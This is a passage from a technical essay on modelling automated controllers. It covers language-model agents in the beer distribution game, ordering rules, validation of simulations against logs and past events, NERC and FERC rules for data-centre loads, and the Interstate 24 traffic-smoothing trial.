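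Researchers trained RL agents on the game before language models could play it. *InvAgent* (2024) describes a 2022 player that used Q-learning with a neural network, and a 2023 refinement that adjusted the rewards to encourage cooperation. Training does not guarantee steady orders. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues trained PPO agents both independently and with a central program that saw the whole chain, and orders still grew upstream in both cases. RL agents also need long training for each new supply chain, whereas a language model can play from written instructions.

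### Four language models run the chain

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to language models. Each week, an agent's prompt listed its costs, delivery times, stock, cases owed, the latest order from its customer, and its own last order and delivery. The agent replied with the number of cases to order. The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, always with the same demand. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of total cost as a percentage of the average.

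| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

Qwen, by far the smallest of the three models, did best. Older models did far worse. In a 20-week version, teams of GPT-4o mini ran up average costs of $7,093, more than twice the student average. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

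The paper reports that agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with people. That saving occurred in the 20-week game, where the Qwen team spent $652 after the researchers shared customer demand with every agent and limited their budgets. This was 62% less than the median student team spent, while the best student team spent $696. The 25-week game had six student teams, whose costs average $6,239 (the paper prints $6,739) and have a median of about $3,530. GPT-5 mini and Llama spent less than the student average but not less than the median.

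The main text calls the best model Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix lists its 20-week results under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which would confuse anyone trying to reproduce the study. All the models are small or older, and a firm buying an ordering agent in late 2026 would probably get a more capable one. Readers can try the game in the group's *The GenAI Beer Distribution Game Simulator*, but it runs on GPT-4o mini, so it will show wilder swings than the better models did.

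### Agent bullwhip

The 30 runs shared the same demand, prompt and model, so a steady ordering policy would have produced nearly the same orders every time. Long and colleagues use the term agent bullwhip for the growth, upstream and over time, of differences between repeated runs of the same AI-operated supply chain under identical demand. They measure it at each stage and week as

variance across runs of this stage's order ÷ variance across runs of the order from the stage below

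A ratio above 1 means that the differences grow upstream. They also compare each stage's variance with its own variance a week earlier.

Agent bullwhip involves differences between runs, so it is separate from the ordinary bullwhip effect. If a factory's orders jump between 0 and 40 cases but follow the same pattern in every run, the ordinary bullwhip is severe and the agent bullwhip is zero. A planner could learn everything about that simulation from one run, but when there is agent bullwhip, one run shows only one of many possible order patterns.

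The researchers held customer demand at four cases a week to confirm that the agents caused the differences. Orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer but much more upstream and in later weeks. An early difference of a case or two changes the stock, the cases owed and the deliveries under way, which all feed into later decisions.

Long and colleagues explain the growth with a simplified chain in which every stage follows an order-up-to rule but its target wavers at random. For stage k, counting from the retailer, they prove that

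variance across runs ≥ 2σ² × (1 + Γ + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

σ is the typical size of the wavering, θ the number of weeks the target covers, and λ the weight of the latest order in the forecast. The factor 2 is there because a target that is one case too high adds a case to this week's order and takes one off the next. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If each target wavers by one case, the retailer's orders typically differ between runs by at least 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 7.5. The model allows negative orders and treats each stage's wavering as independent, although four copies of one model may well make shared errors.

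Majority voting, a common remedy for erratic answers, means asking a model the same question many times and using the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per decision, and the orders varied as much as before. They conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy, so more answers repeat the same faulty reasoning. The model may also give two answers almost equally often. If it would say 8 cases 51% of the time and 16 cases 49% of the time, a vote among 100 answers would still pick 16 in roughly four votes out of ten. The median would switch between 8 and 16 in the same way, and it did no better in the experiment.

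### Spending limits and training

The simplest measure that worked was a budget. In the 25-week game, Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. For Qwen, this cut the average cost by 22%, the highest cost by 45% and the spread from 26% to 12%. In the 20-week game, a budget cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, but only 3% for Qwen. The budget may have helped Qwen more in the longer game because Qwen's occasional excessive orders had more time to raise costs.

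The researchers set the order cap knowing that customers in the 25-week game would buy 184 cases in all. A real company would have to set its cap from a forecast, and if an emergency tripled demand, a cap at twice the expected amount would block orders that people needed. A disaster simulation should therefore include the cap as it exists in the company's software, along with whoever has the authority to lift it.

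Training Qwen on the task worked better still. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the current model plays a group of games and is then adjusted to favour decisions that were followed by lower costs than those in the other games. The training games drew demand at random from two statistical distributions, and the test used the standard step in demand from four to eight cases. All four stages shared one model, trained on experience from every stage.

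| Qwen in the 25-week game | Average cost | Highest cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a budget | About $1,240 | About $1,570 | 12% |
| Shared training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

When each stage instead trained a separate model on its own costs, orders became only slightly steadier, extreme orders remained, and the chain cost more than with the untrained model. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs system-wide cost information. Their experiment does not quite show this, because the best version of shared training, whose results they report, also rewarded each agent for its own later costs. The successful and failed versions therefore differ mainly in whether the four stages learned as one model.

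Four rival companies that each train an agent on their own records resemble the failed version, while four that buy the same trained agent from one vendor resemble the successful one. But the vendor's agent may perform worse when neighbouring companies use something else, because it trained only alongside copies of itself.

### Why beer-game studies disagree

Other studies of language models in the beer game seem to reach conflicting conclusions, in large part because their agents are given different information.

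Jiang and colleagues ran each set-up 32 times for 20 periods, with customer demand drawn at random from 0 to 8, a range the agents knew. Sharing stock levels and backlogs between stages reduced order variance in every team of identical models. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock information gave little benefit and often made the swings in orders worse, while sharing current customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38% for all four models they tested. In their game, upstream agents benefit from demand information because they don't otherwise know that demand has doubled. In Jiang and colleagues' game, the agents already know the range of demand, so it is more useful to learn how much stock the other stages have. The studies also used different measures, order variance for Jiang and colleagues and cost for Long and colleagues.

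The effect of giving one agent a better model depends on the other agents in the chain. Jiang and colleagues replaced one agent in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1 agents with a stronger reasoning model. At any stage above the retailer, the stronger agent lowered its own costs but raised those of the whole chain, because it responded to distorted orders in ways that better served itself. A chain of only stronger agents did better. A companion study, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), found that two stronger agents, which shared information with each other, could make a chain of weak Llama agents almost as stable as an all-Qwen chain. It also found that sharing between two neighbouring stages worked about as well as sharing across the whole chain.

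Prompts also affect agents' behaviour, but unpredictably. When Long and colleagues replaced the instruction "minimize total costs" with one to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. Their table shows GPT-5 mini's costs rising by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a structured series of questions to reduce GPT-4o's costs and order swings, especially at the distributor and factory. In *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, agents told to avoid risk held the most stock, while agents told to be neutral or to seek risk behaved much like agents given no risk instruction.

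*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts one language-model agent in the retailer's role for 25 weeks, while fixed formulas run the other three stages of the supply chain. With DeepSeek-V3, total cost ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 across nine ways of organising the agent's reasoning. The cheapest method had several copies of the model discuss each order before placing it, but the same method was the most expensive of the nine with GPT-4.1. Modellers therefore cannot assume that a result from one language model will hold for another, even with identical instructions.

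### Standing in for human planners

Researchers also use language models as substitutes for people in the beer game. Jiang and colleagues found that all their agents neglected stock in transit, as people tend to, reducing an order less for a case on its way than for a case already in the warehouse.

Language-model teams resemble human players less closely in games that go badly. Without information sharing, the median order variance was 12 to 23 for the language-model teams and 20 to 31 for human players at two universities. The averages were 29 to 58 for the models but 1,148 to 8,434 for the people, because some people placed enormous orders. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found the same pattern when they repeated nine published experiments on business decisions, including a beer game. The models often reproduced the direction of a human bias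 but missed the spread and the extremes of human answers. Adjusting the settings that control how randomly a model answers narrowed the gap more reliably than asking it to reason step by step.

Using language models to simulate human planners will make a supply chain look safer than it is. Modellers can better predict rare, large shortages by basing some planners' habits, including the worst ones, on records of real ordering.

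### What companies run

The agent results described in this section come from benchmarks and games such as the beer game, so they provide little evidence of how a deployed agent would order. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* describes current practice as written rules, with people who step in when demand shifts or supply conditions change unexpectedly. Long and colleagues report that language models in supply chains have so far mostly been used for narrow tasks, such as forecasting demand or supporting a single replenishment decision. They also cite field research from 2007 showing that the size of the bullwhip effect varies considerably between operating environments.

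Results from one benchmark suggest where language models would help. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports scores on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems. The table shows scores for the problems based on real demand data (higher is better).

| Delivery time | Base-stock rule | Gemini 3 Flash places the order | Gemini 3 Flash revises the rule's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
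| Four periods | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The rule beat the language model when deliveries took a fixed four periods. This fits the finding that language models neglect stock in transit. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) likewise attributes trouble with seven-day deliveries to the stock hidden in the pipeline. The model did better when delivery times were random, which the rule handled poorly. In all three rows, letting the model revise the rule's order did at least as well as using either alone.

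For a study of a supply chain in late 2026, a reasonable default is to simulate a written ordering rule that uses a forecast and that people occasionally override, with language-model agents as a separate scenario. The variance of a company's weekly orders divided by the variance of its weekly sales measures how much it amplifies changes in demand. The modeller can calculate this ratio from the company's records and adjust the simulated rule until it produces the same ratio.

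### Coding an ordering agent

For an agent that follows the order-up-to rule, the forecast and the delivery time have the largest effect on swings in orders. The table shows the minimum variance of the factory's orders, as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, for a supply chain with four identical stages that share no data.

| Weeks covered (L) | Forecast averages 5 weeks | Forecast averages 10 weeks |
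|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 73 | 10 |
| 4 | 227 | 20 |

A longer average steadies orders along the chain but responds slowly to lasting changes. A ten-week average reflects only half of a permanent rise after five weeks. A learned forecasting model has no averaging period p, but the modeller can measure its sensitivity by raising one week of its input by 50 cases and recording how far the forecast moves. The shop's forecast moved by 10 cases, a fifth of the increase.

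Delivery times should depend on the supplier's stock. If the simulation always delivers after two weeks, even from an empty warehouse, it removes the shortages that make agents over-order. The modeller also has to decide how a supplier divides scarce stock. Suppose a supplier has 100 cases and two shops each need 100. If it divides the cases in proportion to orders, each shop gets 50, but one shop can get 75 by ordering 300. A written rule never exaggerates its orders this way, but a language model that reads a message about rationing might, so the modeller should test the agent with such messages.

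Ordering in batches makes orders swing even when demand is constant. A shop that sells exactly 10 cases a day but orders in pallets of 100 orders nothing for nine days and 100 cases on the tenth. If 100 such shops order on unrelated days, their combined orders average 1,000 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 300. If they all order on the same day, the supplier receives orders for 10,000 cases that day and none for the next nine.

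To replace a language-model agent with a fitted rule, the modeller can extend the formula given earlier for the 100 shops by adding a weight w for stock in transit:

order = forecast sales + k × (target − stock − w × stock in transit) + random variation

The target then has to include the stock that should normally be in transit. A value of w below 1 reproduces the neglect that Jiang and colleagues found. The random variation has to be added to each order as the agent places it, because adding it to the final cost would leave out how it compounds through stock and deliveries.

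A study needs repeated runs under the same demand as well as runs under different demand. For a 25-week game with four agents, 10 runs on each of 20 demand paths take 20,000 model calls, or $200 at one cent each. The average variance within a path measures the agents' inconsistency. The variance between the path averages, minus a tenth of the average within-path variance, measures the effect of demand. The subtraction removes the agents' inconsistency that remains after averaging ten runs. Detecting rare failures takes more runs. If one game in 50 ends in a disaster, 30 runs have a 55% chance of containing none.

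### From orders to trucks, power and water

Swings in orders change the number of lorries needed. If a lorry carries 50 cases, the factory in the first table normally fills two a week for the distributor, but the distributor's order of 237 cases after the busy week needs five. A transport model should receive whole lorries on particular days, because a weekly average would hide the rush. It should also be able to refuse some lorries, because when carriers are full, as in the freight study, deliveries take longer and L rises. With a five-week forecast, a road closure that adds one week to every delivery raises the four-stage minimum from 20 to 73, so the companies' orders swing more just as the transport system has less capacity.

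The effect on the power grid is often too small to include. If making a case takes 50 kilowatt-hours, the factory's 192 extra cases add 57 kW to its average demand over the week. A thousand such factories raising production at the same time would add 57 MW, which is below the 100 MW limit for omissions in the earlier grid study. A factory also has a maximum production rate, so the simulation should represent a large order as a longer period at full load, not a higher peak.

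Shortages can do more damage than swings when another system depends on the product. Suppose the water company in the invented town uses two drums of disinfectant a day and reorders when 12 are left. A delivery normally takes four days, so it arrives when four drums are left. If other customers' orders have emptied the supplier's warehouse and the delivery takes eight days, the town has no disinfectant for the last two days. With an agent-run supplier, the warehouse may be empty in only some runs. The water simulation should therefore draw delivery times from many runs of the supply chain, because if it used an average, the drums could always arrive before the store runs out.

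## Checking the representation against tests and real events

A simulation can produce plausible numbers even when its controllers do not behave like the real ones. The modeller can check their behaviour with four kinds of test, starting with tests of single controllers, because a mistake is much easier to trace before its effects spread through the whole model.

### One controller at a time

Grid engineers distinguish verification from validation, and FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) defines both. Verification means checking the model's structure and settings against the equipment's design and settings documents. Validation means comparing simulation results with measurements.

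Each check finds mistakes that the other can miss. Verification would catch a model that gives a solar plant a deadband of 0.036 hertz when the real one is 0.1 hertz. But only measuring how the inverters respond to a distorted wave could have revealed the false frequency readings during the Blue Cut Fire.

When logs exist, the modeller passes the recorded inputs to the represented controller and compares its actions with the recorded ones. Suppose the log of the invented town's valve covers a year, or 8,760 hours, and the software shut the valve in 20 of them. A representation that never shuts the valve matches 99.8% of the log but misses every closing. The modeller should therefore score those 20 hours separately and count any closings the representation makes that the real software did not.

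A new installation has no logs, but its owner can test it before it enters service. NERC's alert of May 2026 advises utilities to test a data centre at full load and at no load and, where possible, to raise and lower its supply voltage by at least 10%, with the computers installed and running. These tests measure how the building responds to small changes, but they cannot trigger a counter that acts after three dips in a minute, and the dips in Virginia were far deeper than 10%.

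Testing how working equipment reacts to large disturbances can be dangerous. The standards that FERC approved in February 2026 require many plant owners to supply a detailed plant model that simulates the voltage wave, but exempt older plants whose manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators objected that the exemption leaves planners to find models of plants they can't access. NERC replied that owners would have to deliberately stress their plants to learn how they react to large disturbances, which could endanger the grid. FERC kept the exemption. Planners can use a generic model with settings from similar plants, but those settings are assumptions, so the study should vary them.

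### Why ordinary days prove little

Most logs record ordinary days. A representation that matches them probably has the right units, scaling and connections, and a mismatch is a clear warning. But these logs don't help the modeller choose between two representations that behave differently only in a crisis.

The earlier town with the 6,000 cubic metre tank had two candidate formulas for its pumps, A and B, which agree at every demand up to 900 cubic metres an hour. Suppose the modeller considers them equally likely. Each new observation changes the odds by

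new odds of B against A = old odds × (chance of the observation under B ÷ chance under A)

On an ordinary day, the reading is equally likely under A and B, so the ratio is 1, and after 1,000 such days the odds are still even. Then demand reaches 1,000 for an hour and the pumps deliver about 700. If that reading has a 90% chance under B and a 1% chance under A, that one hour moves the odds to 90 to 1 in favour of B.

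### Replaying a past disturbance

Real emergencies are the most informative test data, provided the modeller has not already used them to build the model. To replay one, the modeller starts the simulation from the state recorded just before the event, imposes only the outside influences, such as the fault, the weather and customer demand, and lets the simulated controllers respond. Feeding in the controllers' recorded actions as well would make almost any model match the record.

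Before running the replay, the modeller should write down what counts as a match. For a power cut, that might be a total loss within 10% of the real one, the main events in the right order, and each event within two seconds of its recorded time. A modeller who sets the limits afterwards will be tempted to make them just wide enough for the simulation to pass.

A replay can match a recorded event even when the controller's rule is wrong. Suppose the valve in the invented town shut three hours into a past outage that began with a full tank of 600 cubic metres. Two rules reproduce this: "shut at half a tank" and "shut three hours after the pumps stop". If the next outage begins with 400 cubic metres, the half-tank rule shuts the valve after one hour, and the homes run dry after six hours. The three-hour rule lets the tank fall to 100 cubic metres before shutting the valve, and the homes run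 dry after four hours and 40 minutes. A second recorded outage with a different starting level would distinguish the rules, but a more precise recording of the first would not.

If the replay fails, it makes sense to correct the model until it succeeds, but an event used to correct the model can no longer serve as a test of it. Severe events are rare, so a careful modeller sets at least one aside for testing from the start. The modeller can also test against events elsewhere if the same product was running there.

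Even a successful replay tests only the controllers that acted. If no sensor failed during the event, the replay does not test how the software handles a sensor failure. The modeller should list which controllers and fallbacks the event exercised and treat the others as untested.

### Looking for known patterns

A simulation with many agents should also reproduce patterns that nobody built into it, a test that ecologists call pattern-oriented modelling. For example, orders in a supply chain model should vary more than sales, and dense traffic on a simulated motorway should break into stop-and-go waves. If the waves never appear, the model cannot be used to test whether a new cruise controller would reduce them.

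A modeller cannot test a model against the same pattern used to tune it. If they adjusted an ordering rule until the swings in its orders matched a company's records, as the previous section suggested, they have to check something else, such as how long shortages last.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because different causes can produce the same pattern. For example, the variance of orders can be twice that of sales because a forecast overreacts or because a shop orders in full pallets. Sharing sales data along the supply chain would reduce the variance in the first case but not the second, so a model with the wrong cause could pass the test and still lead to a useless remedy. Checking a second pattern in the company's records helps tell the causes apart, since a shop that orders in pallets places no order on most days.

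### Repeating the runs

The last test varies whatever the modeller does not know. With two possible fallbacks, three recent versions of the supplier's model and 200 random seeds, a study needs 1,200 runs. Each of the six combinations should use the same 200 seeds. When the software gives different outputs for the same inputs, as language-model ordering agents do, the modeller also has to repeat runs under identical conditions.

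Suppose homes run dry in 4% of the runs with one version and 9% with the next. With 200 independent runs of each, the difference of five percentage points has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could be chance. With 1,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the difference is almost certainly real. Using the same random seeds for both versions usually makes the comparison more precise. A failure rate based on a small count is also uncertain. If 4 runs in 200 end in failure, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

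Repeated runs show how much the result depends on what the modeller varied, but they cannot reveal a mistake that is in every run. For example, a thousand simulations that omitted Virginia's dip counters would have produced similar wrong results.

### How grid regulation is making the tests possible

All of these tests require settings, measurements and recordings, and grid planners have had few of these for data centres. According to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), computational loads such as data centres have unexpectedly disconnected many times since 2022 in the eastern and Texas grids, and planning studies did not predict these disconnections.

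In September 2025 NERC sent utilities and planners its first alert about large loads, which included questions. The replies showed why the studies had failed. According to Felter's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, most respondents had no direct contact with the loads' owners, which made it hard to get data for models, and few recorded how the loads behaved during disturbances. Connection agreements omitted some design and performance criteria. *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) adds that many organisations had no process for coordinating protection settings, and that many were waiting for another body, such as the regional grid operator, to act.

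On 4 May 2026 NERC followed up with a Level 3 alert, its highest level, which it had used only twice before. Most of the alert's seven "essential actions" supply something a modeller needs for a test.

| What NERC asks utilities and planners to do | What it lets a modeller check |
|---|---|
| Collect the settings of UPS units, protection and reconnection, and use PERC1 or a better model | Whether the model's settings match the building's |
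| Compare the finished building with its model, including load and voltage tests | Whether the model responds to small changes as the building does |
| Install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and capture disturbances at high resolution | Whether the model reproduces a real event |
| Review studies when a load grows, changes its settings or switches use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training | Whether an earlier match still holds |
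| Identify faults that would make many loads drop together, and tell grid operators how much they would lose | Whether the predicted loss matches the next real one |

The other two actions concern direct contact between control rooms and the loads' operators, and changes to the grid so that ordinary faults do not cut off these loads.

Recipients had to reply by 3 August but did not have to carry out the actions, and NERC cannot penalise those who don't. NERC asked, mostly through multiple-choice questions, how much effort each action would take, whether current practice already included it and, if not, in which year it would. The replies can therefore show who plans to collect data, but not whether any model matches the building it represents. NERC was to report the results to FERC within 30 days. Twelve days before the deadline, data centres in Virginia dropped about 3,800 MW of load, and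 PJM began to consider its own ride-through standards (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*).

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on 16 July, orders NERC to file binding standards for computational loads by 31 December and a work plan for the next round of standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already set itself the December deadline, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gives.

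*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the August drafts, which would require owners to supply their settings for tripping, ride-through and recovery. Owners would have to update these settings at least every 13 months and after significant changes, and document that the model's settings represent the installed equipment. Recorders with synchronised clocks would measure all three phases on the grid side of the main transformer, and whoever is responsible for a recorder would have to restore it if it failed.

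These drafts cover verification, so an owner would have to show that the model has the right settings. They leave validation for later, so no one would yet have to show that the model behaves as the building did in a real event. According to Meier, a group at NERC planned to propose standards for model validation and event reporting by the end of 2026, and others for studies of clustered load loss. Until such rules exist, planners will not be required to use the recordings they have.

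The drafts also cover fewer sites than NERC first intended. They apply to loads from 50 MW, but at the time of the alert NERC was working on registering loads from 20 MW. Walton reported that the standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. According to Patel, PJM sent FERC a separate proposal in the same month as NERC.

Buyers in other sectors can ask for the same things by contract. For example, a water company could require the supplier of its valve software to hand over the settings, run an acceptance test, log every input and action, and give notice before an update.

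### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

Few learned controllers have gone from a simulator to real infrastructure at a large enough scale to measure their effect on other users. In one trial that comes close, the CIRCLES consortium, led by four US universities, put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, for five days in the week of 14 November 2022. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the trial as the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic.

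The cars were meant to damp stop-and-go waves, in which drivers brake, overreact and pass the slowdown to the cars behind. A car that keeps a steadier speed absorbs part of the wave, and the drivers following it waste less fuel.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how researchers trained one such controller, though the 100 cars may have used a different version. In the single-lane simulator, the lead car replays a real recording from Interstate 24, followed by one car run by the RL policy and 24 simulated human drivers. Training used 50-second pieces of only four recordings, chosen because they contained waves.

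Members of the team at Berkeley reported in 2025 that their simulations had predicted fuel savings of up to 20% for all traffic in the most congested conditions, with fewer than one car in twenty under control. On the road, they saw what they called a trend of 15 to 20% savings around the controlled cars. The second figure covers only vehicles near a controlled car, so it can't be compared directly with the first. If those vehicles made up a fifth of the traffic, the saving over the whole road would be 3 to 4%.

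The measurements came from almost 300 cameras on more than forty poles, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). Software turned the video into a path for each vehicle, and a formula estimated fuel use from speed and acceleration. If a similar formula guided the training, an error in it would make both the prediction and the measurement look better than they should. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) instead uses the variation in vehicles' speeds, which requires no fuel formula but does not measure fuel savings.

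The trial could not settle how much of the change the learned policy caused, for several reasons:

- **No identical week without the cars.** The camera system was finished only in October 2022, which left little time to record ordinary weeks. Suppose fuel use per mile varies by 10% from one morning to the next. Comparing five mornings with the cars and five without then gives a standard error of 10% × √(2 ÷ 5) = 6.3%, which would hide a saving of 3 or 4%. Reducing the error to 1.5% would take about 90 mornings of each kind.
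- **Different drivers.** Comparing vehicles near a controlled car with vehicles farther away avoids the problem of different days, but drivers who stay behind a steady car may be steadier drivers anyway.
- **Several controllers at once.** The team tested controllers based on mathematical models as well as learned ones, so a result for the whole week does not isolate the RL policy.

The road also differed from the simulator in its share of controlled cars, which was 4% in the simulated line of 25 cars but only about 1 to 3% in real traffic. The simulator has a single lane, so it leaves out drivers who cut into the gap that a controlled car keeps open. Its front car replays a recording, so the same waves arrive in every run, and the simulator cannot show whether enough controlled cars would stop waves from forming.

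The trial is reasonable evidence that a policy trained in a simple simulator can run in real traffic and change it in the predicted direction, but weak evidence about the size of the effect. It took place in the daily congestion that the controllers were built for, so their behaviour during an evacuation or on ice remains untested.

### A checklist for someone else's simulation

A reader who cannot run a simulation can still judge it from its documentation. An item below matters only if failing it could change the study's answer. An hourly model of a reservoir, for example, does not need millisecond time steps.

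| Check | What a sound study contains | Telltale sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which controllers are included | A list of automated decisions with their size and speed, and reasons for leaving others out | Equipment disconnects only when the modeller schedules it, never by its own protection |
| How the study bounds unknown behaviour | Runs with at least two opposite fallbacks | Every controller keeps its normal policy through the worst scenario, or one default trip setting stands in for all unknown ones |
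| Where correlation enters | Shared models, suppliers, data feeds and signals | The total error of the controllers grows only with the square root of their number |
| The time step | A step well below the shortest delay that matters, and a repeat with half the step | Simulated operators always act before the next automatic trip |
| The number of runs | Enough runs to see the rarest outcome that the study discusses | A one-in-1,000 risk estimated from 200 runs, or one curve per scenario |
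| Whether results are ranges | A range for each uncertain assumption, with the assumption that drives it | A single figure such as "1,247 MW", or an average over outcomes that call for different decisions |

If the documentation lacks this information, the reader can ask the modeller for a few extra runs that each change only one setting: one with half the time step, one with the opposite fallback, and one in which all controllers of the same make fail together. Replaying a real event that the modeller did not use to build the model takes more work, but is worth asking for when the study will guide an expensive or dangerous decision.
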